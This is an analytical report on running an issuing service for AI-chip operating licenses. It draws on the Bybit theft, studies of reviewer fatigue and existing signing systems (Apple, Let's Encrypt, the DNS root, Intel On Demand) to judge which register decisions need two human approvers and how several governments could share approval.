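On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. At least three people had to approve any transfer from the wallet, but the attackers altered what those people saw (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). Bybit collected its approvals through a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to put malicious code into the page, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

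Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that the team was making a routine transfer and every signer's screen showed the correct address. They were actually signing a change to the wallet's program that gave the attackers control of the wallet. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code was gone from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

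*The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published the same day by the security firm Trail of Bits, suggested that the attackers had broken into several signers' devices. The forensic reports traced the attack to Safe instead, which is a worse result for dual control because breaking into three devices takes three successful attacks, whereas one altered page deceived every signer. The signers held separate keys but shared a single source of information, so their overlap was 1, and ten signers reading the same page would probably have approved the transfer too.

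The Bybit signers had a source of information besides the screen. Each approval went through a hardware device, but they did not verify the full details on it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* concludes that signers should check a transaction's raw data as well as the screen.

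An insider who maintained an issuing service's review page could show two reviewers an ordinary renewal while sending the hardware security module an oversized license to sign. Reading the raw data would expose this under Petrie's 2024 design, in which a license is three short fields. It would help less under the 2025 design, in which the license answers a random nonce, because nobody can tell which chip produced a random number by looking at it.

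Reviewers would also miss a false enrollment, even if the screen showed each renewal accurately, because the renewals that follow it match the register. The search experiments all had a target somewhere in the picture, but here the screen would show no sign of the problem, so the miss rate would be 100% however hard the reviewers looked.

### Deterrence, collusion and the record

Dual control can deter bad requests as well as detect them, and even weak detection can be enough to deter an insider who has to take the risk repeatedly. Suppose each bad request has a visible fault and the second reviewer refuses only 5% of them, the rate for tired testers in Anthropic's experiment. If the refusals are independent of each other, an insider has a 36% chance of getting 20 such requests through and less than a 5% chance of getting 60 through. Keeping 1,000 chips on daily licenses takes 1,000 approvals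 a day, so he would almost certainly be refused on the first morning, and he would know that beforehand. This deters him only if somebody investigates refusals. If the reviewer sends the request back as a clerical mistake, the insider can try again.

Knowing that a second person will check may also make the first more careful. In Cymek's study, the first inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it concerns how carefully honest people work, not whether a second check deters crime.

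An insider who expects his colleague to notice a bad renewal has to recruit him. The extra bribe is affordable, since two payments the size of the largest known one in the AT&T case would total about 4% of the assumed $20 million value of 1,000 smuggled chips. Making the offer is riskier than paying for it, because the colleague may report it. But an insider whose colleague approves everything doesn't need an accomplice, so a two-person rule forces collusion only to the extent that the second person checks the renewals.

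Finally, two approvals give an investigator two names to start from. The names are less useful if colleagues share accounts, as Microsoft's testers did, or if a false screen deceived the reviewers. At Bybit, the record would have led investigators to signers who believed they were moving money between the company's own wallets.

### When review works

The number of items per reviewer has to be small. None of these studies gives a safe maximum, but the testers' performance had collapsed by 50 prompts, and a reviewer with five cases a day can spend more than an hour on each. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of plans, which cover a whole piece of work. Many of those rejections probably come from users changing their minds rather than spotting a danger, but they do show that people read the plans before they answer.

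Even a short queue can be monotonous if every request in it is honest. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter and mixed in extra displays that always contained one, telling the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An authority could plant false requests in its reviewers' queue, provided that these never led to a usable license. But the benefit in the experiments depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, so the authority would need a good idea of what a real fraud looks like.

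Each reviewer also needs information that the other did not supply. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second helps, but both will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false register entry. If an employee asks to restore a chip that its owner had reported stolen, one reviewer could examine the inspection report while the other telephones the owner, using a number that did not come from the request. An insider would then have to corrupt both sources as well as get past both reviewers.

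The reviewers must also see what the module will sign. The safest arrangement would be a separate device that reads the actual file, shows its contents in words, and runs software that the maintainers of the review page cannot change. A person can check "restore these 40 chips, owned by this company, at this site" on such a device, but could not check a list of 40,000 nonces even if the screen showed every digit correctly.

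## How do existing services sign millions of requests with few human approvals?

At several large signing services, staff already make only a few decisions and software signs everything that follows. Apple does this for the operating systems on its devices, certificate authorities do it for websites, and ICANN and Verisign do it for the top level of the internet's naming system.

### Apple's signatures for single devices

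An iPhone will install an operating system only if Apple has signed that version for that particular phone. The exchange resembles the nonce-based fallback in Petrie's 2024 paper. Apple's *Secure software updates* gives the steps:

1. The device sends Apple's authorization server a cryptographic measurement of each part of the software it wants to install. (A measurement is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.) It also sends a nonce and its ECID, a number unique to its processor.
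2. The server compares the measurements with those of the versions Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the ECID and signs the result.
4. When the device starts up, it verifies that the signature came from Apple and that the signed data match both the software and its own ECID.

People are needed only to decide which versions are on the permitted list. Apple can stop signing an old version that has a known vulnerability, and from then on no iPhone can newly install it. Apple does not say who makes that decision or how many people must agree to it.

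Apple's server can sign a request without identifying the phone's owner. According to Apple, the server checks the software and uses the ECID, the phone's unique chip identifier, only to tie its response to that phone. Apple doesn't treat the ECID as a secret and has little reason to, since a signature for one phone is useless on any other. A stolen phone would presumably get a signature as easily as any other phone. A chip-licensing service would have to check the device instead of the software, so it would need a register of every chip, whereas Apple needs only a list of software versions.

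Apple's signature also controls less than an operating license would. It authorizes installation, and Apple mentions no expiry date. A phone that Apple refuses to update can keep running the system it already has.

### Web certificates

A website's certificate is a signed file that ties the site's name to a public key, so a browser can tell the real site from an impostor. The organizations that issue these files, called certificate authorities, use two layers of keys. Browsers trust the root key directly. It signs certificates for subordinate keys, which sign the certificates for websites.

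The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organization of certificate authorities and browser makers, allow a root key to sign a certificate only when an authorized person deliberately gives a direct command. Root keys may not sign website certificates, so they are used for little besides certifying subordinate keys. The Forum does not require a direct human command for each signature by a subordinate key, so authorities can use these keys to sign automatically.

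The rule for roots requires only one person to order a signature. The Forum requires dual control only for handling the private key. At least two people must take part when an authority backs up, stores or recovers the key, and several must take part in creating it. Getting access to an offline root key therefore probably takes more than one person in practice. Still, the web's rules are a better precedent for requiring two people to guard a key than to decide what it signs.

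The largest certificate authority by number of certificates issued is Let's Encrypt, a free service run by a nonprofit. It issues a certificate roughly as follows:

1. Software on the site owner's server sends an order listing up to 100 website names.
2. Let's Encrypt sets a test that only someone in control of each name should be able to pass, such as placing a given code on the website.
3. Let's Encrypt checks the result from several places on the internet. Since June 15, 2026, the Forum has required at least four remote checkpoints in addition to the main one, each at least 500 kilometers from the others. If there are four, only one may disagree.
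4. Software looks up a record in which the owner of a name can list the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it.
5. Software tests the unsigned certificate for technical errors, and then a subordinate key signs it.

The checkpoints work like reviewers who each have their own source of information, so an attacker who diverts internet traffic near one can deceive that one but probably not the rest. The checkpoints would not stop an insider who changed the software that counts their answers. The Forum is phasing out confirmation by telephone and email, with the last deadlines in March 2028.

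Let's Encrypt first issued more than ten million certificates in a day at the end of September 2025 and was often doing so by the end of that year (Let's Encrypt, 2025). The annual report of ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the service, gives a usual figure of more than eight million a day (ISRG, 2025). Ten million a day is about 116 a second. If two people each spent half a minute on every certificate, the work would take about 20,800 eight-hour shifts a day.

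A million chips of Petrie's 2024 type, on daily licenses, would need a tenth as many signatures as Let's Encrypt issues on a busy day, so volume alone should not be an obstacle. A million chips of the 2025 type, with 1,000 security blocks each, would need a billion signatures a day, or a hundred times the Let's Encrypt figure. Each license would probably take less checking than a website does, but Let's Encrypt's record does not show that a service could keep up that rate.

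#### Shorter certificates and fresher checks

Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days by default. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose that length in 2015 because it was short enough to push site owners toward automation but long enough for people who still renewed by hand. It now advises against renewing by hand. Under the schedule in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, the default will fall to 64 days on February 10, 2027, and to 45 days on February 16, 2028. Site owners can already choose certificates that last 45 or 6 days.

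Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. The Forum's maximum has been 200 days since March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. In Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026), a spokeswoman said that shorter lifetimes reduce the risk from stolen keys and mistakenly issued certificates. A regulator would have much the same reason to prefer short licenses.

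Let's Encrypt is also shortening how long it relies on an old check. Until February 2027, a site owner who has passed a test of control over a domain name can get certificates for it over the next 30 days without another test. The period then falls to 10 days, and in February 2028 to seven hours. After that, almost every renewal will involve a new test of control.

#### Limits on each customer

Let's Encrypt allows each account 300 new orders every three hours, according to its *Rate Limits*. The allowance refills at one order every 36 seconds, so an account could place up to 2,400 orders a day with continuous use. Customers who need more must request an override. The service also limits each registered domain to 50 certificates a week and sets a weekly limit of 5 duplicate certificates, according to a reply on its user forum, *Need a clarification about one of the rate limits*. All these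 limits apply to single customers or domains, so they do not cap how much the service can sign in total.

#### A mistake at the root

A root key can sign the wrong thing even when a human must command it to sign. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours because the certificates for two new roots lacked a mandatory field. Root.cz's *Let's Encrypt pozastavil dočasně vydávání certifikátů kvůli chybě* (2026) reports that the authority had issued those certificates in September 2025, three months after the field became compulsory. The mistake went uncorrected for about eight months, even though people act rarely and deliberately in that part of the system. Let's Encrypt resumed issuing certificates by switching back to its older roots.

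The pause probably hurt few websites. Let's Encrypt advises owners to renew when about two thirds of a certificate's lifetime has passed, so a 90-day certificate normally has a month left at renewal, and a 6-day certificate has two days. Chips of the type Petrie described in 2025 would have a similar margin if they renewed early, but they would lose it in a power cut.

### The DNS root

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates internet names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, records who runs each top-level domain, such as .com. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged records.

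Two organizations hold the keys that sign the root zone, according to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the key signing key, which signs only keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, operates the zone signing key, which signs all the other records.

ICANN's key is in a hardware security module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate it. None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that performs the IANA functions in running the root.

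Each officer has a key to a safe deposit box, but the box opens only if the ceremony administrator, a staff member, also uses a guard key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), the administrator may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal witness. Staff are also not supposed to activate the module without the officers.

The ceremonies take place every three months. IANA scheduled the 62nd for August 12, 2026, to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year, according to its page *DNSSEC Information*. A later version of the page lists the 63rd for November 12, to sign the keys for the first quarter of 2027. Each ceremony thus covers one calendar quarter and takes place 50 days before that quarter begins. If one failed, the officers would have about seven weeks to hold another. But this schedule also means they approve some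 uses of a key nearly five months in advance.

During the quarter, Verisign can sign records with the approved keys without bringing back the officers, who do not review those records. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains that when the operator of a top-level domain wants to change its entry, PTI validates the request and Verisign carries out the change. If PTI failed to catch a false change, Verisign would sign it, however carefully the officers had run the ceremony. The equivalent in chip licensing would be a false enrollment followed by properly signed renewals.

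The ceremony is good at stopping any one organization from using the top key alone. It also makes Verisign's signing authority temporary, since Verisign needs new signatures from ICANN for the next quarter's keys.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold licenses that turn on parts of a chip, unlike Apple's signatures, web certificates and DNS records. It offered Intel On Demand for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a one-time license that activated a feature, either during manufacturing or after the sale, or pay for metered use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo. The features included accelerators for particular kinds of work and a security upgrade.

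Intel has probably stopped developing the service. It archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* cites a Phoronix report that Intel was quietly ending the program. The newer Xeon 6 processors don't support the service, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether owners of the older processors can still buy activations.

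On Demand shows that a chip maker can sell server processors with built-in license checks. It is much less informative about how to run an issuing service, because a one-time activation needs no renewals. On Demand held back only optional features but was still unpopular, according to HotHardware. Owners would presumably object more to a license that controlled the whole chip.

### What people approve in each system

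| Service | What people approve | How often | What runs unattended | How long one approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Software versions that devices may install | When Apple permits or withdraws a version | Signing each device's request | Until Apple withdraws the version |
| Web certificates | Certificates for subordinate keys | When an authority needs a new one | Testing control of names and signing website certificates | Until the subordinate's certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
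| DNS root | Verisign's zone signing keys | Every three months | Signing the zone's records | One calendar quarter |
| Intel On Demand (one-time license) | The sale of a feature | Once per feature | No renewals to sign | Indefinitely, as far as Intel's description shows |

Nobody at Apple or Let's Encrypt approves each request, and the officers at the DNS root do not approve each record. These examples support automating renewals but not enrollment, which would be the hardest thing for a licensing authority to get right.

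How long an approval lasts matters most when the approval was a mistake. Apple's approval of a version lasts until someone withdraws it, whereas ICANN's signature covers only one quarter's keys. A chip register could work either way. If entries lasted until someone removed them, an insider who enrolled a smuggled chip could keep it running for its whole working life. If entries expired after a year unless people approved them again, the insider would have to repeat the deception every year to keep the chip running.

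### Customers who want to evade the rules

Most people who use these services want them to work. A phone's owner wants genuine software, and a website's owner wants visitors to be able to trust the site. A chip-licensing service would have to serve honest owners just as quickly while refusing any who had spent millions of dollars on chips and were trying to deceive it.

Certificate authorities deal with some dishonest applicants, such as a thief who asks for a certificate in a bank's name. The bank has a strong reason to look for the false certificate, and public certificate logs help it do so. A license for a smuggled chip has no similar victim with a reason to look for it.

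The facts behind a chip license are also harder to check than those behind a website certificate. Let's Encrypt's software can test over the internet whether an applicant controls a website, so it can repeat the test every seven hours. A licensing authority needs to know whether a chip is still with its approved owner at its approved site, and attestation alone does not show where the chip is or who has it. If the authority relied on a yearly inspection, it would be using a finding up to 1,250 times as old as Let's Encrypt will allow in 2028, however often it renewed the license.

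AI chips also differ from websites in who checks the signature. A visitor's browser checks a website's certificate, so a dishonest site owner has to deceive software on other people's computers. An AI chip checks its own license while in the possession of the person who may want to defeat it. Apple's devices are closer to AI chips because they also verify signatures in their owners' hands. But Apple applies the rule to Macs only under a setting called Full Security, which suggests that the rule is partly a protection owners can choose to do without, whereas an operating license would have to be mandatory.

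The DNS ceremonies are probably the most attractive model for a licensing authority. Officers could keep one key offline and use it every three months to approve a working key, which would then sign renewals automatically. The chips Petrie describes could not use this arrangement without changes. They would have to verify two signatures, the officers' on the working key and the working key's on the license, and detect when the working key's three months had ended.

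Computers that verify DNS records can check the date, but Petrie's chips count only clock cycles or operations, and a cheating owner could set back any clock he controlled. A thief with last quarter's working key could therefore go on signing licenses that the chips would accept. The authority could set its hardware security module to stop using a key at the end of the quarter, but this would help only if nobody had copied the key out of the module. The authority could also number the working keys and have each chip reject any number lower than the highest it has accepted, as Petrie's 2024 chip does with license IDs, but a smuggled chip that never received a license under the new key would still accept the old one.

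A chip register would change much more often than Apple's list of versions or Verisign's keys. If a million chips each last five years, their owners have to enroll 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day, to keep the fleet the same size. Sales, repairs and moves between sites would add more changes. If the replacements arrived in lots of 1,000, people would have to approve 200 lots a year, or roughly four a week.

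## Which decisions should need two people, and whom should they work for?

A licensing authority with four lots of new chips to approve each week could spend days on each lot if its staff didn't also have to read renewals. Services that already sign in bulk suggest a way to divide the work: people approve a change, and software repeats what they approved until someone changes it again. In chip licensing, people would approve a company's right to run particular chips at a particular site, and the issuing service would then renew those chips' licenses without further approval.

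Not every change to the chip register needs two people. Correcting the spelling of an owner's address is less risky than marking 10,000 stolen chips as active. None of the chip-licensing papers ranks such decisions, but four tests can show whether most of them need a second person. These tests can be inferred from how licenses expire and from how approvals failed at AT&T, Microsoft and Bybit.

### Four tests of a decision

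A decision's reach is the number of chips it affects. A renewal affects one chip, while a change to issuance policy can affect all of them, so a second person protects far more chips by spending an hour reviewing a policy change than by spending it on a renewal.

Reversibility is whether staff can undo the decision before it does harm. Nobody can recall a license from a chip that has accepted it, so a wrong approval usually allows at least one license's worth of computing. For a license of 6.8 days, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $330. Staff can easily delete a wrong entry in the register, but until somebody notices it, the service keeps renewing the chip's license. If nobody noticed for five years, the chip would do $87,600 worth of computing at the same rental price.

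Frequency matters because people stop reading when the queue is long, as Anthropic's testers did within 50 prompts.

Finally, a reviewer has to be able to judge the decision, which usually means getting information the software doesn't have, such as whether the owner of a stolen chip has really recovered it. In a routine renewal, the reviewer has nothing like this to find out.

A second approval matters more when a decision has wide effects and is hard to reverse. It is more likely to catch a mistake when such decisions are infrequent and the reviewer is able to judge them. If reviewers can't understand an important request, adding more of them won't help until someone rewrites it. For example, few people could predict the effect of a new issuance policy from its code, but the authority could run the policy on last week's requests and show reviewers each one it would have decided differently.

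The table applies the tests to nine decisions, assuming a million chips with five-year lives and licenses that last 6.8 days. No such authority exists, so the frequencies marked "perhaps" are guesses. An exceptional license is one that the issuance policy would refuse, such as a 90-day license for a laboratory that can't send requests all winter. A rate cap limits how many licenses the service may issue in a given time, and its headroom is the amount by which it exceeds legitimate demand.

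| Decision | Chips it reaches | Can staff undo it before harm? | How often it arises | Can a reviewer judge it? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | 1 | No, but the harm ends within a week | 147,000 a day | No, nothing has changed | Software |
| Enrollment of new chips | Up to 10,000 | Only if someone notices | A few shipments a week | Yes, from outside records | Two people per shipment |
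| Transfer of ownership | Up to a whole site | Only if someone notices | Perhaps weekly | Yes, by asking both owners | Two people |
| Unblocking a flagged chip | 1 to a few hundred | Only if someone notices | Perhaps daily | Yes, from the reason for the block | Two people, after consulting whoever blocked it |
| Exceptional license | 1 to a whole site | No | Perhaps monthly | Yes, if it states a size and a reason | Two people |
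| Policy change | Up to all | Rarely, since most chips renew within days | Perhaps monthly | Partly, from a trial run | Two people with different employers |
| Raised rate cap | As many as the new headroom allows | Yes, until someone uses the headroom | Perhaps yearly | Yes, against expected demand | Two people with different employers |
| New issuing key | Every chip built to trust it | Not if the chip's public key is permanent | Once per batch of chips | The procedure, but not the key itself | Several people with different employers |
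| Restart after a halt | Every halted chip | No | Rarely | Only once someone has found the cause | Two people with different employers |

A raised cap lets an insider do more damage until staff lower it again. This risk is easy to underrate because raising the cap licenses no chip by itself, and staff could reverse it the same afternoon.

In either of Petrie's designs, a regulator would need the chip maker's help to introduce a new issuing key, because the maker controls the firmware or circuit that holds the matching public key. So even if no rule required a second approval, a regulator's employee couldn't make chips accept a new key without someone at another organization.

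### Why enrollment deserves more attention than renewal

Suppose two people each spend an eight-hour day reviewing the enrollment of a lot of 1,000 new chips, examining one company's ownership, payments and premises. That comes to 58 seconds of human attention per chip, about as much as if two reviewers each spent half a minute on one renewal. But a chip on weekly licenses needs 268 renewals in five years. Reviewing all of them at that rate would take about 280 times as much labor as reviewing the enrollment, and the reviewers would be reading the same device ID over and over.

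At 200 lots a year, this work would occupy about two full-time employees. If register entries expired every year and needed fresh approval, the authority would review 1,000 lots a year and need about nine.

Unblocking a chip probably deserves the most care, since it is the kind of change a smuggler would bribe an insider to make. Reviewers should also be better at catching bad requests here, because such requests would be less rare. Suppose the authority has blocked 3,000 chips, 1,000 because they were smuggled and the rest by mistake. If every owner asks for restoration, one request in three is bad. Each block also has a recorded reason, which gives reviewers a specific claim to check.

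A transfer of ownership is close to a new enrollment, with the advantage that the seller can confirm the buyer's account. Transfers are hard to detect, though, because Petrie's designs tie a license to a chip rather than an owner, so a chip keeps renewing after its owner quietly sells it. If entries expire after a year, the old owner must either admit to the sale or lie about still having the chip.

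### Enrolling a shipment of 10,000 chips

People can't inspect 10,000 device IDs, but they can approve a shipment if software has compared the IDs with records from several organizations. No source describes such a procedure in detail. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list its ingredients: a registry of chips, a chain of custody from the factory, and know-your-customer checks on buyers, like those that banks make. It could work as follows:

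1. When the chips leave the factory, the maker signs a list of their device IDs and public keys and sends it to the authority. Makers would have this information anyway, since Petrie expects them to keep each device's public key for attestation.
2. The exporter supplies the export license and customs declaration. The buyer separately reports how many chips arrived and where it installed them.
3. Each chip signs an attestation that includes a nonce from the authority. This shows that someone has the actual chips and hasn't just copied their numbers. (The chips would have to be able to do this before they had a license.)
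4. Software compares the lists. It rejects the shipment if an ID is missing, appears twice, or is already in the register under another owner or as stolen.
5. One reviewer investigates the buyer, including who owns it and how it paid. The other investigates the site. If each chip needs a kilowatt with its cooling, 10,000 chips need 10 megawatts, and the local power company can say whether it supplies that much.
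6. Both approve a sentence that gives the owner, the site, the number of chips and an expiry date. The sentence carries a fingerprint of the full list, so nobody can swap the IDs afterwards.

This would stop an insider from adding 500 stolen chips to an honest company's shipment, because those chips would not be on the factory's list for that shipment. It would do less against a dishonest buyer whose papers are in order. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, through a shell company or distributor. They then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. The factory and customs records for those chips would match.

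So reviewers should spend most of their time checking the buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If each approval covered 10,000 chips, that would be more than 200 approvals, and reviewers who accepted a false identity on the first would probably accept it on the rest. They should therefore spend much longer on a new buyer's first shipment than on an established buyer's tenth.

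Inspectors visiting a site can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend testing a random one in 1,000 finished devices at the factory, which gives a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them. Sampling works even better at a data center. If a tenth of the chips are missing, asking to see 30 at random will reveal that some are missing 96% of the time. If only one in a hundred is missing, asking to see 30 gives a 26% chance of finding out, and asking to see 300 gives a 95% chance.

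Ten thousand chips is still a lot to risk on one decision. The largest smuggled shipments that Grunewald mentions are that size, and Petrie's 2025 chip is meant to prevent unauthorized use on that scale. A single wrong approval could therefore defeat the purpose of the hardware. Splitting the shipment into smaller lots would help only if the reviewers learned something between lots, such as the result of an inspection.

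### Regulators and chip makers

Petrie would have a regulator make the decisions and chip makers only deliver the signed licenses, which would also spare the regulator most of the work of running servers. The makers' conflict of interest is one reason to prefer public bodies, and O'Gara and colleagues give a broader one, that commercial incentives are less likely to influence public bodies.

A chip maker's conflict of interest could lead it to approve too many licenses. Petrie suggests that governments might persuade makers to adopt licensing by allowing sales that export controls would otherwise forbid. A maker's revenue from those customers would then depend on their chips staying licensed.

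The conflict could also lead a maker to refuse too many licenses. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have trained AI on large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips, in breach of its terms of service, and that hardware controls could help companies enforce such terms. They present this as a reason for companies to cooperate, but it is also a reason not to let a chip maker decide who gets a license, since it could refuse licenses to push customers toward its more expensive products.

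Government approvers can also have conflicts of interest, because they can be under pressure to help a company sell. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a chip bill from the annual defense package. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer that White House policy had shifted toward protecting US chip firms' market share. Senators Warren and Banks allege that Nvidia received approvals to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese entities, some with reported military ties, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*.

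Regulators also have few people. The US agency that enforces export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has what Transformer calls "extremely constrained resources". This shortage would rule out reviewing renewals, but it is a weaker objection to reviewing enrollments. If each lot took a day, reviewing enrollments for a million chips would take two to nine people. Site visits abroad and research into shell companies would increase that number, perhaps severalfold, but not to the thousands of reviewers that daily renewals would require.

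The better argument for involving chip makers is that they know things the regulator doesn't, such as which chips they made, whom they sold them to, and which ones came back for repair. Nvidia may soon know more. The Standard reports that around the start of December 2026, the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking technology.

But a company may not share everything it knows. Nvidia's trade association has publicly doubted that the Chip Security Act's requirements are feasible, but Representative Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account.

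Chip makers are therefore probably more useful as witnesses than as approvers. The maker would sign the factory list and could warn the authority about a suspicious customer, but it would have no vote, because it could use one to block a competitor's customer without giving a reason. If the maker falsified a list, other records might contradict it, such as the customs declaration or an attestation signed by the chip.

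### More than one government

An international scheme would have to divide approval between governments that don't trust each other. One proposed system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes operating licenses among the system's possible uses. It suggests that a chip might accept a license from any one of a set of governments, or require signatures from a majority or from all of them.

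Requiring more signatures makes improper approvals harder but wrongful refusals easier. If *n* governments hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures, a smuggler has to corrupt *k* governments, while *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block an honest owner by refusing to sign. Under the two-thirds rule that Petrie suggested in 2024, six of nine regulators would have to sign to license a chip, and any four could block it.

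Aarne and Petrie worry mainly about wrongful refusal. They point out that if any one of several major states can license a chip, all of them must agree to disable it. That might reassure a country that fears a rival could disable its chips, but it would be useless for enforcing export controls, because a government that wanted the smuggled chips could license them itself.

#### Changing the rules and keeping them

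Aarne and Petrie propose a stricter procedure for rule changes. The second processor's firmware contains the rules, so changing them requires a new firmware version, which every approver has to sign. The approvers would be major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one place, and their public keys would be installed in the device at assembly. A chip would lock when its firmware version expired, for example after three months, or after one month while the firmware was new and likely to need patches.

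If everyone's chips could keep running only with every approver's signature, any approver could shut them down by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current version. A single state can then veto a change but can't stop the existing system from running.

They acknowledge several weaknesses. If approval must be unanimous, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. With three approvers, two can still jointly refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If one approver could extend a version alone, it could agree to a stricter rule in public and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centers, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder. Chips could also attest to the version they run, although a state might claim that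 some of its chips had been lost in transit.

They also consider requiring *k* votes out of *n* instead of unanimity, and expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but it should be *n* − *k* + 1, because otherwise the other states would still have the *k* votes needed to pass the change.

The distinction between changing and extending would work for an issuance policy too, although the papers don't apply it there. All the approvers would have to sign a new policy, and a majority could extend the existing one for another three months. If they did neither, the service would stop issuing licenses, and chips would halt as their current licenses ran out. Secret extensions would be less of a problem with a single issuing service, but if each government ran its own, one of them could keep using the old policy.

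An issuance policy applies to all owners, whereas a decision about the register can single out one company. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues make the same distinction between general rules and licenses, and warn that licensing gives the issuer more power over particular owners. They would like governments to be able to prove to each other how they had used that power. Anyone can confirm that a license exists by checking its signature, but it is much harder for a government to prove that it has *not* licensed a certain chip, which is what a suspicious rival would most want to know.

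### Objections to disabling chips at all

Nvidia opposes remote disabling no matter who controls it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published a statement in English and Chinese in August 2025, a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. The statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

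The statement's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US government project from 1993 that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) also relays the argument that users can turn off a software feature and manufacturers can patch it, whereas a flaw in hardware is permanent.

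Some of this doesn't apply to operating licenses. Nvidia was writing about controls that act without the user's knowledge or consent, but an owner whose chips need a license would know about it and would usually forward the license requests. Unlike the Clipper Chip, a license gives its issuer no access to the owner's data. And a chip stops when its license expires, without anyone sending a command to turn it off.

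But Petrie and colleagues themselves describe a license requirement for general use as effectively a remote off-switch. Nvidia's objection about a single point of failure is also strong. Anyone who stopped a central issuing service for a week would stop nearly every chip on weekly licenses, and Nvidia notes that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Aarne and Petrie would exempt personal devices and confine enforcement to specialized AI chips. That would spare much of this equipment, but not a hospital that rents computing from a large data center.

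The papers propose a baseline ruleset, which defines the minimum computing that a chip always allows, even without a license. It might permit any work on small clusters, or particular programs that an authority has permanently approved. This would limit what an insider or a hostile government could do by refusing licenses. But it would be technically difficult, and if the baseline had a loophole, the authority could not reliably make owners install a fix.

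John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushed security requirements could undermine global trust in American chips. The bill he was objecting to concerns chips' location and wouldn't disable them. A foreign customer has more to fear from a license that only the US government can renew, and might buy from Huawei instead, although Transformer reports that Huawei's chips are far behind in quality and scale. The customer's fear depends largely on who can refuse a license. A rule that let one government decline to enroll new chips, but required a second government's agreement to cut off chips already in use, would probably ease much of that fear. It would also slow down cutting off smuggled chips.

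### Two approvers with one employer

Requiring approval from two employees of the same organization can protect it from a dishonest colleague, and would have hindered the early AT&T scheme. It offers little protection from the organization itself. A manager who wants a shipment approved can pressure both employees or replace whichever one objects. An administrator who can reset passwords may be able to log in as each of them. The two employees would probably also share a source of information, as the Bybit signers did.

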